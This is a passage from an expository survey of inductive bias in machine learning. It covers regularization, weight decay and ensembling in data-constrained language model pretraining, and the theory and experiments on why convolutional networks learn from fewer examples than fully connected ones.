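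The ratio of model size to dataset size rises when the model grows or the dataset shrinks, and a smaller dataset lowers accuracy for any model. At the lowest resolution, the smallest detector scored 0.422 with all the data and 0.389 with a tenth of it. Its ratio rose tenfold, but its size did not change. Testing the claim about model size therefore requires comparing models of different sizes trained on the same data.

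With all the data, the best scores of the five models, from smallest to largest, were 0.463, 0.469, 0.458, 0.455 and 0.452. The largest model has 22 times as many parameters as the smallest and scored about 0.01 lower. At the two lower resolutions, the averages over the four data fractions also changed little with model size.

| Parameters | 416 pixels | 640 pixels | 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
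| 2.6 million | 0.409 | 0.433 | 0.444 |
| 9.5 million | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| 20.1 million | 0.419 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| 25.4 million | 0.399 | 0.413 | 0.410 |
| 57.0 million | 0.413 | 0.429 | 0.390 |

At 416 pixels, the largest model slightly beat the smallest. A clear drop appears only at 1,280 pixels. Some runs are missing there because the models did not fit in memory, so the averages may not cover the same data. All models trained for 50 passes over the data with identical settings, whereas Bornschein and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each size.

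The learning curves give some support for an effect of model size. Going from half the data to all of it raised the score of the 25.4-million-parameter model by 0.025 and that of the smallest model by only 0.007, so the larger model had more to gain from further examples. But most of the trend in the main plot probably comes from the amount of data. The practical advice of Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi still holds, because a model that is 22 times smaller and about as accurate is the better choice for a cheap device.

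### When size does hurt

Noise is the best-documented condition for overfitting, and the wavy-line experiment by Geman and colleagues showed its effect early on. The linear example above shows how this happens: fitting each noisy label distorts a model near the interpolation threshold. On the UCI datasets, the networks also trailed the forests least where the labels were cleanest.

Weak regularization makes overfitting worse. For the plain networks that Brigato and Iocchi trained on small CIFAR-10 samples, a dropout rate of 70% in the last layer improved accuracy at every network size, by around 5 points for the smallest network. Standard data augmentation also improved accuracy substantially. Bornschein and colleagues often saw accuracy drop slightly when the training error levelled off, which early stopping would have avoided. They could usually reduce the drop by tuning the learning rate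 better and making the network larger, whereas the textbook remedy is to make it smaller.

The lack of useful pretraining is a plausible third condition, but the evidence for it is thin. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi started from detectors pretrained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They argue that this gave the larger models no advantage, because the detectors scored at most 0.004 on solar panels before further training. But COCO has no category for solar panels, so a detector trained on it would score near zero even if its internal features were useful. A fair test would compare pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

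Smaller networks sometimes do clearly better. *Less is More* (2025) describes a tiny network that solves puzzles by applying the same few layers repeatedly. Cutting it from four layers to two, and repeating them more often to keep the computation about equal, raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 79.5% to 87.4%. The paper attributes the gain to scarce data. But the two-layer version also reuses each weight more often, which is a stronger structural assumption, so the gain may come from that or from the smaller size.

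A large network that visibly overfits may still be the best one available. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that when language models train repeatedly on a small body of text, larger models start to overfit sooner but still reach a lower best loss. In behavioral cloning, where a network learns to control a machine by copying recorded actions, *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that overfitting often improved performance. Larger datasets from the same source sometimes gave slightly worse results, even with networks of half a billion parameters. The researchers have no settled explanation, but one of their hypotheses is that the network works like a lookup of the most similar recorded situation, which can succeed despite overfitting as long as the features that define similarity are general.

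## How far can regularization stretch a fixed body of text?

Training language models on a fixed body of text is a fairly controlled test of the claim that small samples need a strong bias, because the sample size stays the same while researchers vary the network's size and the strength of its regularization, which is a soft bias. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its loss is the same cross-entropy that image classifiers minimize, averaged over tokens and measured in nats. A loss 0.1 nats lower means the model gives the right token about 10% more probability on a typical prediction. Validation loss is the same loss measured on text held back from training.

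Developers have usually trained language models on most of their text only once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while training computation grows fourfold. Developers can use the extra computation to train larger networks or make repeated passes over the same text, but neither increases the sample size.

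With ordinary settings, extra passes over the same text soon stop helping. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained networks repeatedly on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. Training loss fell with every pass, but validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger networks reached the minimum after fewer passes.

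Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with 200 million tokens. They used the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each network size, but a network with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse than one with 600 million, and a nearly tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1. An influential 2023 scaling law by Muennighoff and co-authors predicts that loss falls with every extra pass, but they removed most of the overfitting runs before fitting it.

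### Thirty times the usual weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. In the best run by Kim and colleagues with 300 million parameters and the usual setting, that fraction was 0.0001 at the peak learning rate. A weight with no support from the text would have taken nearly 7,000 steps to halve, longer than the whole run. After they retuned all the settings together, the fraction was 0.0048, and such a weight would halve in about 145 steps, or more than five times per pass through the text. A connection that only a few passages support is unlikely to survive at that rate.

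To find the best settings, they repeatedly changed the learning rate, the number of passes or the weight decay by one notch, and stopped when no single change helped. The best weight decay was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. At these settings, loss fell steadily as networks grew, up to seven parameters per token. (A common rule for training on plentiful text is 20 tokens per parameter.) The steady improvement disappeared when they gave every network the weight decay that suited the smallest, so the apparent harm from size had come from weak regularization.

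Their losses closely follow the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / W^1.02

where W is the number of parameters in billions. An infinitely large network would therefore reach 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best network under the standard recipe. By their estimate, the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much text to get to 3.43. That figure depends on a curve with three adjustable numbers fitted to four points, but the 1.4-billion-parameter network that they actually trained was already worth 2.09 times the text.

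### The best strength at each sample size

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim most directly in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, searching for the best settings at every combination of five network sizes and four sample sizes. The table gives the best weight decay.

| Parameters | 100M tokens | 200M tokens | 300M tokens | 400M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
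| 140 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

With four times as much text, the best weight decay fell to a quarter of its value for four of the five networks and to half for the other. Kim and colleagues also found that it fell as the text grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Smaller samples therefore need more weight decay, roughly in inverse proportion to their size.

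That proportion may mean that the learner with 100 million tokens needs no stronger assumptions than the one with 400 million. In Bayesian learning, the prior counts once while each example adds its own evidence, so a fixed prior has a weight of 1/n in the average over n examples. Training balances weight decay against the average loss, so keeping the same prior would require roughly halving the weight decay whenever the text doubles. The learner with less text would then need a higher setting only to keep its assumptions the same. This fits the argument by Goldblum and colleagues that one learner could serve small and large samples alike. The match is approximate, because the search tried only settings a factor of two apart and the optimizer, AdamW, rescales gradients before it applies them.

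The effect of network size is harder to interpret. With 100 million tokens, the best weight decay rose eightfold from the smallest network to the largest, but the best learning rate fell tenfold. The fraction of each weight removed per step, which is the product of the two, was therefore 0.004 for the smallest network and 0.0032 for the largest, with lower values in between. The comparison between sample sizes avoids this problem because, for each network size, the best learning rate was the same at every sample size.

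Heavy weight decay also helps only in some cases, because the best setting depends on the size of the network relative to the text. Xu and colleagues' smallest network did best at the customary 0.1 once it had 300 million tokens, although they describe the best setting as consistently much larger than that. Their networks with 72, 140 and 257 million parameters all did best at 0.4 when they had 100, 200 and 400 million tokens respectively.

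These experiments provide little evidence on the other half of the claim, that harder problems need a stronger bias. Both teams tuned their networks on web text, and Xu and colleagues reused those settings for computer code without retuning.

### Diffusion models and masked inputs

Ordinary language models predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the context on both sides. Two teams reported in 2025 that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text is scarce. They trained both kinds of model with a weight decay of 0.1, so Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with stronger regularization.

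| Validation loss | 140M parameters | 257M parameters | 664M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

The diffusion models' lead vanished at all three sizes. The figure for a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss, so this doesn't show that ordinary models are better. Xu and colleagues retuned the ordinary models' learning rate and number of passes as well as their weight decay, so weight decay alone doesn't explain the whole drop in loss from 3.88 to 3.42. For the diffusion models they changed only the weight decay, and the loss of the middle-sized one fell from 3.60 to 3.48.

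Weakly regularized diffusion models had still held up far better over hundreds of passes than weakly regularized ordinary language models, which suggested that random masking itself regularizes. Xu and colleagues tested this with masked-input regularization. For each training passage, they make a second copy, replace a random share of its tokens (between none and half) with a blank marker, and train the model to predict the next token in both copies. The loss on the masked copy counts 0.4 times as much as the loss on the clean one. The finished model works exactly like an ordinary language model, but training takes more computation.

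Adding masked copies to strong weight decay lowered the loss in every matched comparison. The gain was about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at the two largest sizes. On code, all five networks improved by 0.008 to 0.020. Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a toy model in which every passage contains details that identify it and features that carry over to other passages. A network can lower its training loss by memorizing the details, and masking makes them unreliable. This fits their examples, where the masked copies helped most when the right token was often an ordinary word or punctuation mark after an odd context, such as a rare name or text in mixed scripts. The benefits of the two methods may add up because weight decay penalizes large weights whatever they compute, whereas masking penalizes reliance on any particular token.

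On separate tests, accuracy on yes/no reading questions rose from 45% to 55%, only 5 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on science questions rose by 2.2 points, which is not much larger than the statistical error of either score.

To express the improvement as extra text, Xu and colleagues fitted a new scaling law. The standard law for language models, called Chinchilla, adds one term for network size and a separate one for text, which implies that extra text helps small and large networks equally. In their experiments it helped large ones more. Their law, SoftQ, joins the two:

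loss = c + (A / W^ρ + B / n^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here c is the loss that would remain with unlimited text and parameters, and A, B, α and ρ are fitted constants. The first term in the brackets dominates when the network is small, so extra text does little, and the second dominates when there is little text. Fitted to the three smaller samples, the law predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla. According to this law, for samples of 200 to 400 million tokens, masking inputs lowers the loss about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

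Neither team's law is reliable far beyond the data it was fitted to. Kim and colleagues fitted a loss limit of about 1.9 nats for unlimited text, with a data-scaling exponent of 0.23 to 0.24. For infinitely large networks, the law from Xu and colleagues gives a limit of 0.3 and an exponent of 0.125, although both teams drew their web text from the same collection. Within the range that Kim and colleagues measured, their three main recipes had nearly the same exponent. According to that fit, better regularization and averaging act like multiplying the amount of text by a constant factor, and they do not make error fall faster as text is added.

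### Why several networks beat one

Kim and colleagues also trained several networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text, then averaged the scores that each network turns into probabilities. Averaging just three networks of 300 million parameters each beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

Yang and colleagues work out the reason for squared error. Squaring the average of K errors produces K² products. In K of them, a member's error multiplies itself, and in the remaining K² − K, it multiplies the error of another member. The expected loss of the ensemble is therefore

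C + (S − C) / K

where S is the expected squared error of one member and C is the expected product of two members' errors on the same input. If S is 1 and C is 0.6, one network has a loss of 1, four have 0.7, eight have 0.65, and no number of networks gets below 0.6. The difference S − C is variance that comes from the members' random features, and averaging divides it by K. The errors in C are common to all members, because they learned from the same text with the same bias.

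In this theory, S keeps growing as training continues on the same examples, while C stays bounded. Averaging removes the part that makes validation loss rise, so an ensemble can often benefit from longer training than a single network can. The mathematics covers a simple model that is linear in fixed random features, with exactly as many parameters as examples and no label noise, but real language models behaved similarly. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, averaging reduced the late rise in validation loss and delayed the best stopping point. With 100 million tokens and equal computation, four averaged networks reached a loss 0.16 nats lower than one network of twice the width, or about 17% more probability on the right token. Kim and colleagues likewise found that the loss above the limit shrank at a rate close to 1/K.

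Averaging also changes how much bias each member should have. A single network of 300 million parameters did best with 16 passes and a weight decay of 1.6, but an ensemble did best when its members trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay. Each member then overfits more, but averaging cancels much of the damage. The new settings lowered the estimated limit for ensembles of that size from 3.34 to 3.27.

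Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble with an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. That figure depends on one extrapolation built on another. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the standard recipe trained on 3.75 times as much text.

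Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues transferred most of its advantage to one small network. They had eight networks of 300 million parameters generate new text, then trained a fresh network of the same size on a mixture of generated and real text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single network trained on the real text alone. The new network did best with a weight decay of 0.1, the customary value. Billions of generated tokens had made heavy weight decay unnecessary. They contained nothing that the eight networks had not learned from the same 200 million tokens of real text, but they passed on those networks' inductive bias.

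Weight decay also failed to help when Kim and colleagues continued training Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on mathematical text, probably because it pulls weights toward zero and the weights Meta had already trained were a more useful reference point. Averaging still helped. Eight networks trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored a mean of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one trained on all 73 billion tokens with standard settings scored 39.2%.

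### Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this setting into an open competition. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest validation loss wins. One track places almost no limit on computation. For the starting entry, Q Labs first chose the Muon optimizer, which beat AdamW and two others when trained on the text repeatedly. They then enlarged the network. Without suitable regularization, a network with 2.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 1.4 billion. Heavy weight decay restored the gains from size, and dropout improved the result further.

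The records in the nearly unlimited track up to early March 2026 show how much each later change contributed.

| Change | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| One network of 2.7 billion parameters, weight decay 1.6, dropout 10% | 3.402 |
| Average eight such networks | 3.264 |
| Simplify how word information enters each layer; new activation function | 3.218 |
| Add links from early to late layers, and gates on the attention units | 3.185 |
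| Train each network 1.5 times as long | 3.166 |
| Train each network partly to imitate the one before it | 3.126 |

Averaging brought the largest single gain, 0.138, compared with 0.079 for the two rounds of architectural changes together. In the one-hour track, reshuffling the text before every pass lowered the loss by 0.026, about as much as a typical architectural change.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with networks of 1.8 billion parameters. Their baseline averaged eight networks, each trained for 32 passes, and reached 3.048. Their method uses the same total of 256 passes for two long runs and saves a copy of the network every two passes. In each two-pass cycle, the learning rate starts high, which moves the network to a new solution, and then falls while weight decay rises, which lets the network settle before the copy is saved. After a warm-up, each copy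 also learns to match the probabilities of the copy before it. They use a held-out text of about 132,000 tokens to set each copy's weight in the average.

This reached a loss of 3.003, or 2.987 with 960 passes. Without the imitation step, the loss at 256 passes was 3.028. When Mandal and colleagues limited the weighting step to eight copies, it chose only two of the eight with the lowest individual losses. The other six were weaker copies that made up for one another's errors.

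Slowrun converts each loss into an equivalent amount of text using a reference curve from a simpler set of networks trained on up to 2 billion tokens. On this curve, the baseline of eight networks counts as 10 times the data and the best result as 12.9 times. These multiples are not comparable with the 5.17 times from Kim and colleagues, because their standard recipe already included repeated passes tuned for each size. The Slowrun reference only gets down to a loss of 4.73 with 100 million tokens, and the single regularized network at the top of the table, with a loss of 3.402, already counts as nearly four times the data.

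The networks of Mandal and colleagues also run ten of their middle layers five times in a row, which adds depth without adding parameters. This is a structural assumption, like the repeated layers of the tiny Sudoku network. The baseline also used this repetition, but only in the second half of training, so some of the tenfold figure comes from architecture rather than from weight decay or averaging.

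### BabyLM

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. Its smallest English track limits entrants to 10 million words of text and 100 million words of total training input, which allows ten passes through the text. Rewritten passages count toward the budget, and entrants cannot improve their results by training for hundreds of passes, as they can in Slowrun. The overall score averages nine measures, including grammar, tracking objects as they move, everyday physical reasoning, and how well the model's word predictions match human reading times.

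On 8 September 2026, the top two models in this track came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system built them. For the first model, it restated texts more compactly and used the words it saved for more training material. For the second, it trained the first model further while hiding more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so that the model had to use information from further away. It also added a term that kept predictions on ordinary inputs from drifting. Two runs of this method, with different random seeds, both beat ordinary further training from the same starting model.

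The gains were small. The two models scored 42.02 and 42.25, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. Hiding nearby clues resembles masked-input regularization, since both steer the model away from a shortcut that the training text rewards. Some abilities, such as physical reasoning, hardly appeared. The ten models that the team compared scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on it, while random guessing scores 37.5.

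## How many examples does convolutional structure save?

Weight decay helps with many kinds of data because it assumes little about them. Convolution is a hard constraint that assumes much more and suits inputs laid out in space, such as images. For a few simple tasks, researchers have calculated how many training examples it saves.

### Three ways to connect a layer

Take a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and cut it into 16 square patches of 49 pixels each. A layer of 16 units can read the image in three ways:

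- In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel, which makes 16 × 784 = 12,544 weights.
- In a locally connected layer, every unit reads one patch and has its own 49 weights, or 784 in all.
- In a convolutional layer, every unit reads one patch, and all 16 units use the same 49 weights.

A convolutional layer assumes locality, meaning that useful patterns fit inside a small neighbourhood, and weight sharing, meaning that a pattern has the same significance wherever it appears. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989) describes the output of such a layer as a feature map. A single unit with a small field of view scans the image, and the map records its response at each position. In most convolutional networks, the patches the unit sees overlap, and each layer computes many feature maps, called channels.

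Wilson's recipe for turning a fully connected network into a convolutional one shows that a fully connected layer can compute anything a convolutional layer can. Convolution's advantage must therefore come from what training finds with limited examples or limited computation.

Having fewer weights doesn't explain the advantage either. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at several depths and widths, and the convolutional ones did clearly better regardless of the number of weights.

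### A signal in one of sixteen patches

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, designed a task in which both assumptions hold. An image consists of k patches of d pixels, and the signal is a fixed pattern of d numbers unknown to the learner. Each example contains the signal in a randomly chosen patch, either unchanged (label +1) or with every sign reversed (label −1), plus random noise across the whole image. The learner has to predict the label. The task is modeled on a photograph of a cat, where the cat can be anywhere in the frame and the rest is background.

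| Network | Examples needed | With k = 16 and d = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | k²d | 12,544 |
| Locally connected | k(k + d) | 1,040 |
| Convolutional | k + d | 65 |

The figure for fully connected networks is a lower bound on the number of examples needed, and the other two are upper bounds. All three omit constants, logarithmic factors and the noise variance, which multiplies each figure by the same amount.

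The factor d arises because the signal consists of d unknown numbers. One factor of k comes from the patches' locations being unknown. For a signal in a given position, the fully connected network has to estimate a pattern over all 784 pixels, although only 49 of them matter.

The other factor of k arises because the network has no built-in assumption that the signal is the same everywhere, so it has to learn the pattern separately for each of the 16 positions. Only about one example in 16 has the signal in any given position. Each position needs on the order of 784 examples of its own, so the total is on the order of 16 × 784 = 12,544.

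Locality removes the first of these requirements, because each unit reads only one patch. Weight sharing removes the second, because every example helps to estimate the same 49 numbers. In the parity problem, an expert's hint reduced the number of examples needed from 22 to 12. Here, two assumptions that can each be stated in one sentence reduce it by more than 99%. Both are hard constraints, so they have to be true.

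A convolutional network has only d numbers to learn, so one would expect it to need only d examples. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, though they add that efficient training may really require it. Their experiments suggest that it does. When they fixed the patch size at 20 pixels and raised the number of patches from 10 to 30, the number of examples the networks needed grew in proportion to k.

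In those experiments, locally connected networks needed 10 to 20 times as many examples as convolutional ones. Fully connected networks needed so many more that measuring the number would have taken too much computation, so the evidence for that gap is the theorem and an extrapolated curve.

The theorems are also weaker at realistic sizes than the table suggests. They require faint noise, with a variance of at most about 1/k, which lowers the fully connected minimum from 12,544 examples to 784 or fewer. The guarantee for locally connected networks always requires at least 80 × k × ln(kd) examples, or about 8,500 for this image. The theorems therefore do not prove that locality helps at this size, although they do for much larger patches. The formulas show how the requirements grow, but they are not a reliable basis for deciding how many images to collect.

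### Why the proof restricts the training algorithm

A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one, so a suitable training procedure could delete the right connections, tie the remaining weights together and learn from 65 examples. A proof that fully connected networks need more examples therefore can't cover every possible training method and has to use some property of the methods people actually apply.

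Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, based the first rigorous proof of this kind on a symmetry. Suppose we replace the 784 pixel values of each image with 784 weighted sums of those values, using the same weights for every image and choosing them so that the distances between images stay the same. This is an orthogonal transformation. A simple example is shuffling the pixels of every image into the same new order. The transformed photographs would look like static to a person.

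A fully connected network that starts from random Gaussian weights and learns by gradient descent does equally well, on average, on the original and transformed data. Applying the same transformation to the first layer's starting weights leaves every unit's response unchanged, so the gradients match and the two training runs stay in step to the end. Because the weights are Gaussian, the transformed starting weights are as likely as the original ones. This result holds at any depth and width, and with momentum or ordinary weight decay.

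A network that learns a task from n examples in this way would therefore also learn every transformed version of that task from n examples. So n has to be large enough to distinguish all those versions, almost none of which resemble real-world tasks. The transformation does not preserve which pixels are neighbours, so this kind of training cannot favour local patterns from the start.

Li and colleagues' simplest example has d inputs, exactly one of which is nonzero. That input is +1 or −1, and its value is the label. Because of the symmetry in how a fully connected network is trained, its prediction for a new input can depend only on how much that input overlaps with the training inputs. With 784 inputs and fewer than 392 examples, at least half of all new inputs have their nonzero value in a position that no training example covered. The network can only guess on these, so it is wrong at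 least a quarter of the time overall. A network with one weight shared across all positions can learn the rule from a single example.

In the main result of "Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?", each input consists of 2d random numbers, and the label depends on whether the first half or the second half has the larger sum of squares. A small convolutional network needs a number of examples that does not depend on d. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples if rotating or reflecting all the inputs in the same way does not change its training method's predictions. Such a method needs as many examples for the original rule as for any rotated or reflected version, and these versions include one for every d × d orthogonal matrix. Each matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit toward finding them. For an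 input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d is 1,536, so the matrix has about 1.2 million free numbers.

Li and colleagues also tried this type of rule on real CIFAR-10 photographs, labelling each one by whether its red or green channel had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer.

The popular optimizer Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the full symmetry. Shuffling the pixels still doesn't affect it, but mixing their values does. For such methods, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap between fully connected and convolutional networks. Suppose a row of 784 pixels contains two white ones, and the task is to tell whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs about 78 examples just to reach an average error of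 a quarter, while a convolutional network needs seven for a 95% chance of learning the rule perfectly.

Lahoti and colleagues object that the sum-of-squares rule is unlike vision because it depends on the entire image at once and has no moving signal. They designed the moving-signal task to address this, and proved their lower bounds for the same family of training methods.

### Locality without weight sharing

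Locality can also save computation. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied rules that depend on k consecutive input bits at a fixed but unknown position. If the input has 100 bits and k = 7, a learner that knows the relevant bits are adjacent has 94 positions to consider, instead of about 16 billion ways to choose any 7 bits. This reduces its uncertainty about their location from about 34 bits of information to less than 7.

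"Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks" studies rules in which k consecutive input bits determine the label. It proves that gradient descent can train a convolutional network of manageable size on these rules, provided that k grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If the rule is a parity, a fully connected network of similar size makes no progress because its gradient is nearly zero, as it is for ordinary parities. The convolutional network avoids this problem because it only has to consider combinations of neighboring bits, and there are far fewer of those.

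The proof never uses weight sharing, so it also works for locally connected networks. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that locality is probably the main reason for the success of convolutional networks. Their task is a poor test of that conclusion, though, because the pattern always appears in the same place and weight sharing helps only with patterns whose position varies.

### Five networks from 1989

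In a 1989 technical report, LeCun compared five networks on handwritten digits, using 320 training images and 160 test images of 16 × 16 pixels. Each network had more built-in structure than the one before.

| Network | Independent weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 80% |
| One fully connected hidden layer | about 3,200 | 87% |
| Two locally connected hidden layers | 1,226 | 88.5% |
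| Two local hidden layers, weight sharing in the first | 1,132 | 94% |
| Two local hidden layers, weight sharing in both | 1,060 | 98.4% |

The last three networks have nearly the same number of weights, so the rise of almost 10 points between them comes from how the weights are arranged. Locality alone added only 1.5 points, or two or three images out of 160, which is the opposite of what Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's conclusion would suggest.

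The way LeCun made the digits explains much of this. He started with 12 mouse drawings of each digit, placed every drawing at four horizontal positions, and randomly split the resulting 480 images into training and test sets. By simple counting, about 97% of test images were shifted copies of a drawing that was also in the training set. The test therefore measured tolerance to small shifts far more than the ability to read new handwriting, and weight sharing is the assumption that handles shifts. The experiment is good evidence that a bias that fits the task is valuable when there are only 32 examples per class, but weaker evidence of how the two assumptions would compare on other images.

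### Learning from a single image

In 2020, Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors trained networks to output the same image they received as input, using a picture of a handwritten 7 as the only training example. Copying the input and always drawing that 7 would both fit this example perfectly. ICLR Blogposts' *How does the inductive bias influence the generalization capability of neural networks?* describes the results, which depended strongly on the architecture.

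The result for a fully connected network with one layer follows from a short calculation. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the direction of the training image. An image of 784 pixels can vary in 784 independent directions, so training on one example determines the weights along one direction and leaves them at their random initial values along the other 783. The network reproduced images that resembled the 7 fairly well and turned dissimilar ones into noise. Deeper fully connected networks tended to learn the constant rule, producing something like the 7 for any input.

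A shallow convolutional network learned to copy its input. Weight sharing makes this possible because the same small filter has to produce the right output at each of the 784 positions, so one picture works like hundreds of small examples, although the blank background contributes nothing. Convolutional networks of medium depth became edge detectors, and one with 20 layers drew the 7 for every input. The convolutional structure allowed both copying and always drawing the 7, and depth determined which of them training reached.

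Extra width did much less harm than extra depth. The largest network in the comparison, a five-layer convolutional network with 78 million weights, generalized better than a six-layer fully connected network with 3.6 million. ICLR Blogposts rightly calls this comparison unfair, because copying an image is a local operation that works the same way at every position, which suits convolution perfectly. The unfairness is useful here because it separates the effect of a well-matched bias from that of size.

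### Can a fully connected network discover convolution?

If convolution amounts to two assumptions about images, a flexible network might learn them from enough images. Networks have not usually done so with ordinary training. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) reports that earlier fully connected networks developed neither local connections nor shared weights without specially designed regularization, and performed significantly worse than convolutional networks.

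Behnam Neyshabur designed one such regularizer, β-LASSO, in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020). It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets a weight to exactly zero whenever it becomes too small. β controls how aggressively it zeroes small weights.

| Dataset | β = 0 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.45% | 85.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.58% | 59.56% |
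| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.80% | 94.07% |

With β = 50, the fully connected network performed almost as well as locally connected and convolutional networks of the same general design. The first-layer weights that survived were on neighbouring pixels, much as in a locally connected network. The penalty treats every weight alike, so the method would work equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. The network must therefore have learned which pixels were neighbours from the photographs.

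A fully connected network needs so many examples in the moving-signal task because it has to make this same kind of discovery. The penalty breaks the full symmetry that Li and colleagues relied on, so it may reduce the number of examples needed, but their smaller gap for methods unaffected by shuffling still applies. Neyshabur's network learned from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and recovered locality but not weight sharing. The result doesn't show that such a penalty can replace built-in structure when there are only a few hundred images.

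*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* reports that fully connected networks can learn both parts of the structure without a special penalty, but the inputs need local regularities beyond correlations between pairs of pixels, such as sharp edges in photographs. These regularities usually take more examples to estimate than pairwise correlations do, which is one more reason to expect a network that has to discover convolution to need a large sample.

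In 2019, d'Ascoli and co-authors trained a convolutional network for a while, rewrote it as a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function, and continued training without the convolutional constraint. The resulting network always performed better than a fully connected network trained from random weights, and its weights stayed close to the convolutional pattern. When they removed the constraint at an intermediate point in training, the network even outperformed the convolutional one it came from. Good solutions therefore exist among fully connected networks, but ordinary training from random weights did not reach them. The constraint was most useful early on, when it steered training toward those solutions, and keeping it to the end could reduce accuracy.

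## When does a weaker bias overtake a stronger one?

A constraint that helps early in training can hurt later, and a similar reversal can happen as the sample grows. Suppose that after n examples, a learner with a strong bias has an error of 0.02 + 10/n, and a learner with a weak bias has an error of 100/n. The strong bias leaves less to learn from examples, so the part of the error that shrinks with data is ten times smaller. But its assumption is slightly wrong, so the error never falls below 0.02.

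| Sample size | Error with the strong bias | Error with the weak bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.100 |
| 4,500 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 50,000 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The errors are equal when 0.02 = 90/n, so the learners meet at n = 4,500. Beyond that, the strongly biased learner gains almost nothing from extra data. In general, if the errors are f + s/n and w/n, the learners meet at

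n = (w − s)/f

Several things move this point:

- A more accurate assumption postpones it. If f is 0.002 instead of 0.02, the learners meet at 45,000 examples.
- A harder problem postpones it too, if both learners then need ten times as many examples. With errors of 0.02 + 100/n and 1,000/n, they also meet at 45,000.
- Better training for the weakly biased learner brings it forward. If w falls from 100 to 50, they meet at 2,000.
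- A slow learning rate can push it out of reach. If the weakly biased learner's error is n^(−1/4), the kind of rate to expect from a learner that assumes only smoothness in four dimensions, it catches up at about 6.2 million examples.

The curves never cross if the strong assumption is exactly true. Then f is 0, and the strongly biased learner has a tenth of the weakly biased learner's error at every sample size, although at a million examples the errors are 0.00001 and 0.0001, a difference that would matter to few people. The curves also never cross if the weakly biased learner's error floor is at least as high as f, for instance because its network is too small.

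A soft bias can remove the need to choose between a weaker and a stronger bias, as the penalized polynomial did. Wilson cites similar experiments in which networks with a soft preference for a symmetry often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the data had the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

### The 2020 comparison on photographs

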